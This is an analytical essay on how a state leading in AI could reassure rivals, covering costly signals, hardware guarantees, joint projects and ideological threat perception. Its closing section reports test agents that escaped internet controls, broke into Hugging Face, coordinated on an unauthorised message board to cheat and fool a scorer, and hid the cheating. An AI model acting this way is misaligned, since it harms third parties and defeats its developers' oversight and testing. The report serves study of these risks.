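In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) distinguishes four kinds of cost by when the state bears them and whether they depend on what it does afterwards. The table gives examples for a state that wants to look harmless.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The payment depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk cost: building a research centre for a rival's scientists | Reducible cost: a deposit that it gets back if it behaves |
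| **It pays later** | Installment cost: running that centre every year | Tied hands: a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

Most research on these signals is about threats. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. The cost of building the base is sunk, and the cost of guarding and staffing it comes in installments. Both costs help convince an enemy that the United States would fight for the ally, because a country that didn't care about the ally wouldn't spend the money.

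This reasoning fails when a state wants to show restraint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being left alone until it has its advantage is worth 10 to a restrained leader, which will enjoy the peace, and 100 to an aggressive one, which will use the advantage to attack. The restrained leader would accept any sunk cost up to 10 to avoid a preventive war. The aggressive leader would accept the same cost, so a rival learns nothing from seeing it. A sunk cost of 50 would be worse, because only the aggressive leader would accept it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

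A deposit works differently because the leader loses it only if it attacks. Suppose the aggressive leader would get 10 if it refrained from attacking, and 100 minus the deposit if it attacked. With a deposit of 80, it would get 20 by attacking, so it would attack. Only a deposit above 90 would deter it. A restrained leader can afford such a deposit because it will get the money back.

The rival still can't tell from the deposit which kind of leader paid it, because both kinds would rather pay than face a preventive war. But if the deposit is large enough, the rival doesn't need to know. A large deposit also helps with the type shift problem, since it restrains the next president as much as the one who paid it. It helps much less with the power shift problem. If AI progress raised the prize for attacking from 100 to 1,000, the leader would need to have deposited more than 990.

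The leading state could also stake its reputation on a public promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that this stake is large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it again, but that matters less to a state that no longer needs them. Reputation would still matter somewhat, because most leaders would rather be rich and admired than rule the world as tyrants, but probably not enough to reassure anyone by itself.

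People also don't respond to signals quite as the theory says they should. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments tested threats, but if the result carries over to restraint, it is slightly alarming, because a small reducible cost might calm a rival without being nearly large enough to stop the leader from attacking.

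Governments won't all read a signal the same way either. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested Israeli legislators and found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved they thought another state was. The weight legislators gave these signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. A gesture from Washington could therefore persuade one faction in Beijing and leave another convinced it was a trick.

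### Who would hold the deposit?

After Rome defeated Philip V of Macedon in 197 BCE, Philip had to send his younger son Demetrius to Rome as a hostage. Rome sent Demetrius home several years later, after Philip had helped it in a war against the Seleucid king Antiochus. The arrangement worked because Rome was stronger than Macedon and could keep hold of Demetrius. If an AI leader handed over something valuable to guarantee that it wouldn't abuse its advantage, the recipient would be weaker, and the leader could use that advantage to take the guarantee back.

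Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could consist of AI chips. The United States would keep many of them in a country that it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would never need to be returned, because the United States could use the chips all along. It would also have to attack its victim and the chips at the same moment, which is harder than attacking the victim alone.

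The arrangement would give the host a good deal of power. It could threaten to destroy the chips over a trade dispute, and a third country could try to bribe or invade it. The chips would also have to be a large share of the American total to be worth more than a successful attack. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today, and that seems right.

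They also consider penalties that take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if any participating state complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty has little effect if it depends on governments that can refuse to carry it out.

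Machines wouldn't refuse an order to attack, so one proposal is a device that would, for example, cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy would have a strong reason to fool the sensors and trigger the device.

### Giving up the ability to attack

A leader could go further and make itself unable to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that can't design new weapons or break into foreign networks, or systems that can but always refuse. It might also build what the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields, weapons that can fire only after somebody else has attacked.

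If rivals were sure that such a guarantee was in place, they would have no reason to fear the leader's AI, whoever governed the country. Convincing them would be difficult because they would have to check every powerful system they knew of and confirm that there were no others, which might mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States. Even a system that refused all military work could help invent a new material or engine that engineers later used in a weapon.

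AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee that covers this year's model gives little assurance if that model can help to develop one without any guarantee. The leader could try to build systems that refuse to work on unguaranteed successors, but nobody knows how to make such a restriction survive many generations of models. A restriction that nobody could ever remove could also be dangerous, because it would prevent developers from correcting a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

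Narrow limits are easier to automate. A missile that disables itself in a particular country's airspace only has to determine its location, whereas an active shield has to detect whether a war has started, and both sides would try to deceive it. A similar limit has already been used on ground weapons. According to press reports, the United States modified the rocket launchers it gave Ukraine in 2022 so that they couldn't fire its longest-range missiles. It sent Ukraine some of those missiles the following year, so the limit lasted only as long as Washington wanted it to.

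Chinese companies have already given up the option of cutting off access to some of their models by publishing them in a way that Beijing can't reverse, though probably not to reassure other countries. This should reassure a government that fears being cut off, but not one that fears an attack.

### How much reassurance is enough?

Everything so far assumes a rival that is certain the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that this leader will get it, or that the leader would misuse it. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case the reassurance only has to last until they catch up. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty makes restraint much more practical.

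Suppose a rival assigns a probability of 0.4 to the advantage being possible, 0.5 to the leader gaining it if it is possible, and 0.5 to the leader misusing it after gaining it. The danger is the product of these probabilities, 0.10. If the leader's signals lower the last probability to 0.2, the danger falls by 60 percent, to 0.04, even though the rival still sees a one in five chance that the leader would misuse the advantage.

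Whether a 0.04 chance of disaster is low enough depends on how the rival would respond. One of the models in *Demonstrating Restraint* implies that a state will fight only if the chance of disaster is greater than the loss from fighting divided by the loss from the disaster. Suppose that losing its independence would be a loss of 100 for the rival, and that resistance works. If a war against a nuclear power would mean a loss of 80, the rival won't start one at either 0.10 or 0.04. If sabotaging data centres would mean a loss of 6, it will do so at 0.10 but not at 0.04. If joining a counter-coalition would mean a loss of only 2, it will join in both cases. Partial reassurance may therefore be enough to prevent violent responses but not those that would harm the rival least, such as joining a counter-coalition.

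The reassurance can also wear off without the leader doing anything wrong:

| What the rival believes | Before the signals | After the signals | After the signals and further AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advantage is possible | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The leader gains it, if possible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The leader misuses it, if it gains it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Danger | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

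In the last column, the leader's reputation is as good as before, but the danger is higher than at the start. To bring the danger back to 0.04, the leader would have to lower the chance of misuse from one in five to about one in twenty.

### Building trust in small steps

Andrew Kydd's model of mistrust shows how confident a state must be before it cooperates. He also showed how two suspicious states could become more confident by starting with a small issue. A peaceful state cooperates on it and a hostile one grabs what it can, so each learns what the other is like before they turn to a larger issue.

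The first step must be small enough that a peaceful state will risk it, but large enough that a hostile state won't cooperate just to cheat later. Yoder and Haynes describe a two-round version of Kydd's one-round game. A peaceful state has the same payoffs as in Kydd's game, so it does best when both states cooperate. A hostile state's payoffs differ only in that it gets 2 for exploiting the other state and 1 for mutual cooperation. The first-round payoffs are some fraction or multiple of the second-round payoffs.

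If each side thinks the other is peaceful with probability *t*, a hostile state won't take a first step larger than 2*t* times the later stakes just to appear peaceful. When *t* is below one half, a peaceful state will risk any first step smaller than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the later stakes.

| Chance that the other side is peaceful | A hostile state won't fake a step larger than | A peaceful state won't risk a step larger than |
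|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 67% of the later stakes | 200% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.00% | 2.04% |

Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable step, however little they trust each other. This is true in the model, but for very suspicious states the range of suitable steps is so narrow that they would need to measure the stakes to within a few hundredths of a percent, which no foreign ministry can do.

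Undergraduates who played the game for Yoder and Haynes behaved roughly as Kydd expected. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves in that round came from peaceful players, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was peaceful. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, the figure was nearly 85%, but far fewer peaceful players risked cooperating. Pairs of peaceful players ended up cooperating most often when the first round's relative value was between these two.

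Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each admitted the other's inspectors. The Soviet Union gave up a lot, but its thousands of remaining long-range warheads would have kept it safe even if Reagan had turned out to be hostile. Gorbachev also took steps that his rivals could not exploit, such as freeing the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986.

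An AI leader could also try to show that it means no harm by reporting the software flaws that its models find. Each time it reports a flaw in a program used around the world, it gives up a way of attacking others, which is a bigger sacrifice for an aggressive state than for a peaceful one. But other governments can see only the repairs, not the flaws that the leader has kept for itself. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years. In 2017, thieves published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and North Korean hackers used the tool to attack computers around the world.

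A growing AI lead also makes it harder for the leader to prove that it is peaceful. Suppose each side gives the other a 1 in 10 chance of being peaceful, and the leader takes a conciliatory step worth 22% of the later stakes. That is the right size to show peaceful intent, but if AI then makes the later stakes ten times larger, the step was worth only 2.2% of them, and a hostile leader would gladly have taken it too. A rival that expects fast progress will discount the step from the beginning. The leader would have to keep taking larger steps as its lead grew, even though it would then have the least reason to take them.

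### Limits inside models and chips

Developers already write documents that set out how a model should behave, and they train the model to follow them. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. This would be cheap, and outsiders could test whether the public models complied. But the training sometimes fails, and anyone with a copy of the model can undo it cheaply, so the American government could use a version without the rule. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests that the Pentagon would resist limits it hadn't chosen.

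Congress could make such rules harder to drop by requiring a public process to change them. Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress a larger say over the use of force, though existing proposals would not cover the case they care about, an AI-assisted first strike. One bill required the president to consult Congress about any combat operation expected to last more than a week, but an AI-assisted first strike might last an afternoon and involve no soldiers. Some reforms could even alarm people. If the Pentagon announced strict new rules for weapons invented by AI, foreign governments might reasonably conclude that it already had such weapons.

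Hardware is harder to alter than software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor in a tamper-resistant casing. The second processor could certify what the chip had computed, or block forbidden computations, without revealing the model. This might get around the usual problem with AI arms control, that inspectors can't tell civilian from military use without seeing secrets.

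China would have to trust the second processor, and the Chinese government is already suspicious of American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia said there weren't any. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design its own processor and that every chip could carry both. The chip would lock unless the two processors agreed, so a hidden flaw in one wouldn't be enough to let anyone cheat.

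Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If a cheat had slipped 1,000 tampered chips into the supply, testing one chip in a thousand would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching at least one. Testing one in 200 would raise this to 99%, so catching a large fraud wouldn't be especially expensive.

The system would need several years of development, and millions of chips already exist without it. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and all new chips carry the second processor, the old ones will make up only about 6% of the total after three years. But that 6% would equal all the computing power in the world when the three years began, which is enough to do anything that AI could do at that time.

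A chip also has very little information about how it is being used. Aarne and Petrie admit that it would have difficulty detecting whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone carried parcels or bombs. It could therefore enforce a limit on a model's size much more easily than a promise not to attack anyone.

Leaders and followers in AI want different promises. A leader would prefer to give what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, under which it develops AI as fast as it likes but agrees not to use it to attack other countries or undermine their nuclear deterrents. Followers have reason to insist on a balance of power guarantee, which limits the lead through caps on computing, shared models or a mutual veto. If they accept the weaker promise and an unforeseen weapon appears ten years later, they will be too far behind to respond.

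### Sharing the project

A leading state could also reassure other countries by developing AI with them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies develop frontier AI together. He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a national or corporate one. Foreign staff would notice an alarming change of direction early, and their governments could object as partners in the project.

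The last great project of this kind, the atomic bomb, is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada worked on it with the United States, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Roosevelt died in April 1945. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that ended nearly all nuclear cooperation. Britain had contributed many of the early ideas but had no bomb and no factories to make one, so it had to build its own, which it tested in 1952. An ally in a joint AI project would be wise to ask for working copies of the models and some of the chips on its own soil.

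An allied project would also do little to reassure the countries outside it. In Belfield's plan, the allies combine their efforts first and make agreements with adversaries last. Beijing would see the earlier stages as a counter-coalition with the world's best AI. China could set up a similar project with its own partners, and Washington would see that in much the same way.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would avoid the need to trust a leader by stopping the race. Its members would agree not to develop superintelligence, and only members could own chips that might lead to it if left unsupervised. Countries would still have to decide who moves first. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet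 Union wanted the bombs gone before it accepted controls, and the two countries never reached an agreement.

### How the United States reassured its allies after 1945

The United States after 1945 is the best evidence that a dominant state can make itself acceptable to others. Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that bind everyone, including itself. The United States chose to build institutions, among them NATO, the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. In return for accepting some limits on its power, it got an order that other states had reasons to keep even if American power later declined.

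Ikenberry says that binding institutions limit the "returns to power". In a country with a working constitution, the party that loses an election doesn't take up arms, because the winners can't do whatever they like and the losers may win next time. He thinks alliances and trade rules did something similar for Western Europe and Japan. He also thinks democracies are better at binding themselves, because foreigners can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. Britain tried to build weaker institutions of this kind in 1815, but they achieved little, partly because powers such as Russia, where policy depended on Tsar Alexander's moods, couldn't make lasting commitments.

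Western Europe might have stayed close to the United States anyway because it feared the Soviet Union. Ikenberry answers that the alliances survived the Soviet collapse. Walt's theory can also explain their survival, since the United States was far away and had no designs on its allies' territory, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Ikenberry also concedes that the United States tried to bind the others while leaving itself as free as possible. It still holds enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions alone. China has the same power in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded, so if China led in AI, it might well offer the world similar institutions.

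Ikenberry's argument applies better to friends than to enemies. NATO did not reassure the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War. Ikenberry argues, however, that by 1990 Western institutions had made Soviet leaders less afraid that the West would take advantage of them, which helped them accept a united Germany inside NATO. Many Russians later decided that accepting it had been a mistake. His *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, written after Russia and the West had fallen out again, describes the American-led order as in crisis.

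The United States also needed its allies in 1945. It couldn't defend Western Europe without bases and soldiers there, so its allies could make demands. An AI leader would need other countries for chip-making equipment, customers and places to put data centres, but it would need them less as its own machines took over more of the work. Followers that want binding institutions would do better to ask while the leader still depends on other countries.

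## Does ideology decide who fears an AI leader?

The institutions that reassured Western Europe after 1945 did little to reassure Moscow. One explanation is that most of Western Europe's governments were democracies like the United States, while the Soviet Union was a communist dictatorship that the Americans hoped would fail. If that is right, an American lead in AI would worry Beijing much more than Berlin, even if Washington treated them alike. Walt thought ideology was a fairly weak cause of alliances. The political scientists Mark Haas and John Owen think it largely determines whom a government fears.

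### Why Walt played ideology down

Early in the Cold War, George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, expected communist countries to fall out with one another, while his opponents in the Truman administration expected them to stay united. China and the Soviet Union fell out around 1960, and in 1969 their troops fought on the Ussuri river. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt concludes that ideology influences states less than threats do, and that many alliances that look ideological are a form of balancing.

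Walt also found that some ideologies divide the governments that share them. Pan-Arabists believed that all Arabs belonged in one state, which raised the question of who would run it. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, Egyptian officials took charge in Damascus, and Syrian officers ended the union in 1961. Soviet communism had a similar problem, since it called for one world movement under one leading party.

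Liberal democracy has no such requirement. A Danish liberal can admire the American constitution without taking orders from Washington, so an alliance of democracies should be easier to hold together. But if its members had to run their ministries on American models and let American officials decide which models were safe, they would start to have the same complaint as Syria.

Walt thought ideology had some influence, especially on states that already felt secure, because they were freer to choose allies they liked.

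### What Haas thinks leaders fear

Ideological distance is how far apart two governments are in the principles by which they rule and claim legitimacy. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), Haas argues that leaders judge threats largely by this distance, mainly because a rival's success can spread its principles to their own country. For example, if a republic is rich and stable, people in a neighboring monarchy may want a republic too. The king's opponents also gain a model to copy and perhaps a patron, so he could lose his throne without an invasion.

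Haas gives two further reasons. Leaders tend to assume that governments unlike their own will eventually become hostile to them, and ideological distance makes it easier for governments to misread each other's messages.

His account of the 1930s concerns Britain and France, which needed Soviet help against Germany and failed to get it. France signed a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union in 1935, but its generals avoided serious planning with the Red Army. In 1936 a left-wing coalition that included the French Communist Party won an election, and a huge wave of strikes followed. Many French conservatives, once the most anti-German people in the country, came to believe a Soviet alliance would help the communists at home. In April 1939 Moscow proposed a three-way alliance. Britain and France sent a military mission that August on a slow merchant ship, and the British delegation arrived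 without written authority to negotiate. Stalin signed his pact with Hitler within two weeks of the mission's arrival.

Haas argues in *Frenemies* that ideology divided these governments even as the shared danger pushed them together. Which force is stronger depends partly on what Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, calls regime vulnerability, a country's susceptibility to ideological change at home. The historian Jonathan Haslam goes further in *The Spectre of War*, saying that Europe feared communism more than fascism, and that this is why nobody formed an alliance to stop Hitler.

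Britain and France had other reasons to hesitate. Stalin had just shot or imprisoned much of his officer corps, and Poland, which lay between the Soviet Union and Germany, refused to let Soviet troops in. France did become keener on a deal in 1939, after its government had broken a general strike and the left was weaker, which fits Haas's argument. Britain fits less well, because its communists held a single seat in Parliament, yet it delayed more than France did that summer. Winston Churchill, who had wanted to strangle Bolshevism at birth, was urging a Soviet alliance by then, and as prime minister he offered Stalin help on the day Germany invaded in 1941.

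### Owen on why liberals don't fear America

Owen (2001), in *Transnational Liberalism and U.S. Primacy*, applied a similar idea to explain why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. He argues that how far a state resists American power depends on how politically liberal it is, and he develops the argument in a chapter of Ikenberry's collection *America Unrivaled* (2002). People who share an ideology form a group that crosses borders, and they tend to welcome its gains anywhere. Liberals in Tokyo and Berlin may dislike particular American policies, but they believe the United States wants roughly what they want for their countries. Communists, ultranationalists and theocrats believe, correctly in Owen's view, that the United States would like them out of power.

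His best evidence is disagreement inside one country, where geography and the military balance are the same for everyone. After Mussolini's fall in 1943, Italian communists and socialists feared American power and welcomed Soviet gains, while liberals and Christian Democrats felt the opposite. Czech communists helped bring their country under Soviet control in 1948, which other Czechs dreaded. Walt's theory assumes a state has one view of who threatens it, so it has trouble explaining cases like these.

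Owen's evidence on military spending is weaker. Between 1995 and 1999, real spending was roughly flat in Japan and fell slightly in France, Germany and Britain, while China's rose by 47%. He attributes this to China's antiliberal rulers, but China's economy grew by nearly 40% over the same years, which accounts for most of the rise.

Owen accepts that states set ideology aside when physical danger is great enough, as democratic India did when it turned to Moscow for help against China. So he and Walt agree that ideology has more influence on states that feel safe. They disagree about whether it also affects which states a government sees as dangerous.

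### The case for democracies leading together

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known proposal for an ideological coalition in AI. In an October 2024 essay, he suggested that democracies secure their chip supplies, build AI quickly and slow their adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to spread democracy.

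Anthropic has repeated the core of this argument as a company. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules, and that democracies can lead because they have much more computing power. Rival companies use similar language. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, describes a "democratic vision for AI" and an American-led global framework. These companies would earn more if their Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which doesn't make the argument wrong but gives foreigners a reason to discount it.

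Amodei would also limit how democracies use AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises a January 2026 essay in which he names four tools of oppression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises on strategy. He writes that democracies may use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. These limits mainly protect the democracies' own citizens. According to The Decoder, he also advocates using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside."

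### How this sounds in Beijing

A Chinese official who read that sentence could reasonably conclude that a top American developer wanted to use its lead against his government. He might know that Amodei doesn't make American policy, but he would also know that China's own companies answer to the state, and he might assume the same of American ones.

Chinese leaders held this suspicion long before modern AI. Tanner Greer, drawing on an essay by the senior diplomat Fu Ying, writes in *The challenge of ideological insecurities* that they see an enemy that has learned to use values as a weapon to overthrow regimes. An opinion piece in the Star Tribune notes that most communist states have collapsed and that China's leaders fear being next. On this reading, Xi Jinping talks of capitalism's inevitable death partly to steady his own party.

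Beijing's complaints about AI are mostly about exclusion. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. A coalition of democracies would be an exclusive group defined by ideology.

Some Chinese scholars describe the wider quarrel between the United States and China as an ideological security dilemma, in which each side can sincerely believe it is only protecting itself. Americans see an assault on democracy when Beijing censors foreign ideas or courts other autocrats, and China's Communist Party sees an attempt to overthrow the Party when Washington defends democracy abroad.

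### Threatening a regime without threatening its territory

One state's lead in AI could endanger another's government in several ways that involve no invasion. The simplest is through what chatbots tell people about history, religion and politics, since the developer decides how the model is trained to reply. A 2023 Chinese regulation requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, it refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. If American models were much better than Chinese ones, more Chinese people would get around the censors to use them.

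Surveillance is probably more dangerous to a regime than conversation. In 2012 the *New York Times* used public records to show that relatives of Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, had controlled assets worth at least $2.7 billion. Beijing blocked the newspaper's website and has kept it blocked ever since. That investigation took a reporter about a year. An intelligence agency with enough AI could look for the hidden wealth of every provincial party secretary and publish the results during a recession. It could also tell an opposition movement which police commanders were wavering. Either step might frighten China's rulers more than another aircraft carrier would, even though neither would take any of the country's territory.

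Autocracies can use the same tools on democracies, for instance by feeding tailored rumours to each side in a bitter election. But democracies are designed to survive changes of government, while a ruling party that has banned its rivals could lose everything at once.

AI may also make autocrats safer. A government that can read its citizens' messages and spot protests in advance is less vulnerable at home, so on Haas's theory it should fear foreign ideas less and find it easier to ally with democracies. Which effect is larger may depend on who has the better AI. A police state can probably use AI to protect itself if its models are as good as its rivals', but it can't rely on this if they are much worse.

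### What people in 25 countries told Pew

The best survey on trust in the AI powers is by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In spring 2025 it asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *全球民众如何看待人工智能* (2025) reports 28,333 interviews, not counting a separate American sample. The table, from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), gives the median country's figures beside those for Americans.

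| Who would regulate AI | Median country: trust | Median country: don't trust | Americans: trust | Americans: don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

Owen's theory correctly predicts the order of the last two rows, since most of the countries are democracies. It fits individual countries less well. Owen expected Europe to be the most comfortable with American power, but people in most of the European countries distrusted the United States on AI. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, which all hold competitive elections.

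Some results seem closer to what Walt's theory predicts. At least six in ten people in both India and Israel trusted the United States, as did at least half in South Korea. All three countries have dangerous neighbours. Only 7% of Japanese adults trusted China. But Nigerians and Kenyans also trusted the United States, and neither country relies on it against a powerful neighbour.

Ideology had a clear effect within countries, but the divide was between left and right. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, against 15% on the left. In Spain, the figures were 45% and 21%. *The Ideological Peace* reports four survey experiments, conducted in two countries, in which people saw foreign states as less threatening when those states shared their left-wing or right-wing views. Whether the foreign state was a democracy also mattered, and the two effects added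 together. If this carries over to AI, foreign trust in an American lead will rise and fall with American elections, even if America remains a democracy.

The survey can't show whether Walt or Owen is right, because its question was about regulation. Someone can think the US government is too lax to control its companies without expecting it to attack anyone. People also seem to have answered partly from their general opinion of each country. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't.

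People can believe that a country leads in AI without trusting it. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a poll in which people in important countries allied with the United States increasingly named China as the world's AI leader. If Owen is right, that belief should make liberal allies value the United States more.

### Cases that don't fit

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led AI coalition, and The Next Web reported that Canada agreed. Days earlier, the Trump administration had made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its newest models on national security grounds. The business news site PYMNTS reported that Canada and Europe were already trying to depend less on American technology firms, and that the order had sharpened their fear of an American "kill switch". Owen would expect these liberal governments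 to see American power as benign.

He could reply that they are complaining and hedging, which falls well short of arming against the United States, or that they no longer think the American government is as liberal as it was. The second reply is plausible but risky for the theory, because if a critic may reclassify America's ideology whenever an ally becomes nervous, ideology can explain anything. Walt's concept of "threat" has the same problem.

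Some autocracies have instead aligned with the United States on AI. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies with no legal political parties, has since agreed to host a very large American-backed data centre campus. Its rulers evidently don't expect American AI to bring them down, and Washington has given them little reason to, since it has protected Gulf monarchies for decades without insisting on elections.

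In Southeast Asia, too, a government's ideological affinity with China doesn't predict close ties to Beijing, according to The China Project's summary of its interview with the political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Pepinsky, written when the site was called SupChina. In the interview, they argued that dividing the world into democracies and autocracies makes partners harder to find there. The division can be awkward even for a firm democratic ally such as South Korea. In *Threat Perception Variation in the Indo-Pacific*, Kim, Raswant and Wilkins use balance-of-threat theory to examine South Korea's careful path between China and the United States. They think America's ideological framing complicates its efforts to build a regional order.

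The number of competing ideologies also matters. *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War* describes research finding that alliances tend to follow ideology, and to last, when the great powers are split between two systems of government, and are less likely to do so when there are more than two. The contest between American democracy and Chinese one-party rule seems to fit the two-system case. It would fit less well if Europeans came to see their own approach to AI as a third system, and the EU's lead in Pew's survey suggests they might.

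### What ideology adds to the four factors

Much of what Haas and Owen describe fits Walt's theory. When Canadians assume that a democracy won't attack them, they are using ideology to judge intentions. An American campaign to expose Chinese officials or give secrets to an opposition would threaten China's government, and Walt's concept of offensive capability covers threats to a state's control over its own affairs.

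The fear of a rival's successful example does not fit balance-of-threat theory if the theory's factors, including hostile intent, are multiplied together. Suppose the United States could prove that it would never attack China, hack its networks or support its dissidents. Hostile intent would be zero, and so would the threat. But if American AI cured cancers and doubled wages while Chinese AI did neither, the Communist Party would still have to explain why one-party rule was better. The United States could hardly promise not to prosper, and holding chips abroad or building limits into models would not ease the Party's fear of that comparison.

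A government can't use weapons to counter the example another country sets, but it can censor, improve its own performance, or help similar governments stay in power. In 1820 the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed at Troppau to act together against revolutions in other states, and in 1849 a Russian army crushed Hungary's revolt against the Austrian emperor. But Russia and Austria were also rivals in the Balkans, and within five years Austria sided against Russia in the Crimean War.

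Vietnam's communist rulers already treat threats to their territory and threats to their rule separately. In September 2023 they raised the United States to their highest rank of diplomatic partner, largely out of concern about China's power and its claims in the South China Sea. Three months later they signed a joint statement with China pledging to cooperate against "colour revolutions", the name both parties use for popular uprisings that they blame on the West.

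## Can reckless AI development be a threat without hostile intent?

Reckless AI development means building or deploying AI with risks to other states that the developer neither intends nor adequately controls. Such a system could harm a foreign country without anyone choosing to harm it. Walt's four factors cover only how much harm a state could do if it chose to, and how likely it is to make that choice. Vietnam's rulers likewise worry about Chinese warships and Western-backed protests, which another government might decide to use against them.

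A dam can endanger a neighboring country with or without hostile intent. In July 2025 China began building the world's largest hydroelectric dam in Tibet, a short way upstream of India. Some Indian politicians fear that China could release a flood on purpose, and one called the dam a "water bomb". Others fear that an earthquake could break it, since one of the strongest earthquakes ever recorded struck that region in 1950. If China could prove its goodwill, Indians could stop worrying about a deliberate flood, but an earthquake would be as dangerous as before.

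Recklessness is also different from the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. In a security dilemma, a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't tell that the weapons are defensive, and the neighbour arms in return, so both end up less safe. The neighbour fears an attack, and reliable proof that none is planned would solve the problem. But a neighbour that fears an accident may understand the state's intentions perfectly and still be right to worry. The security dilemma can also make accidents more likely, because states hurry when they are frightened.

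### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can exploit software flaws to learn which safeguards they need. In July 2026, models taking such a test got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this was done by a research model that the company never meant to release and that had weaker safeguards than its public products.

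Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. OpenAI had set many copies of its models, called agents, to work on separate tasks in isolation. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often in their recorded reasoning was to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

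The attack didn't raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test lacked the check they were trying to beat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

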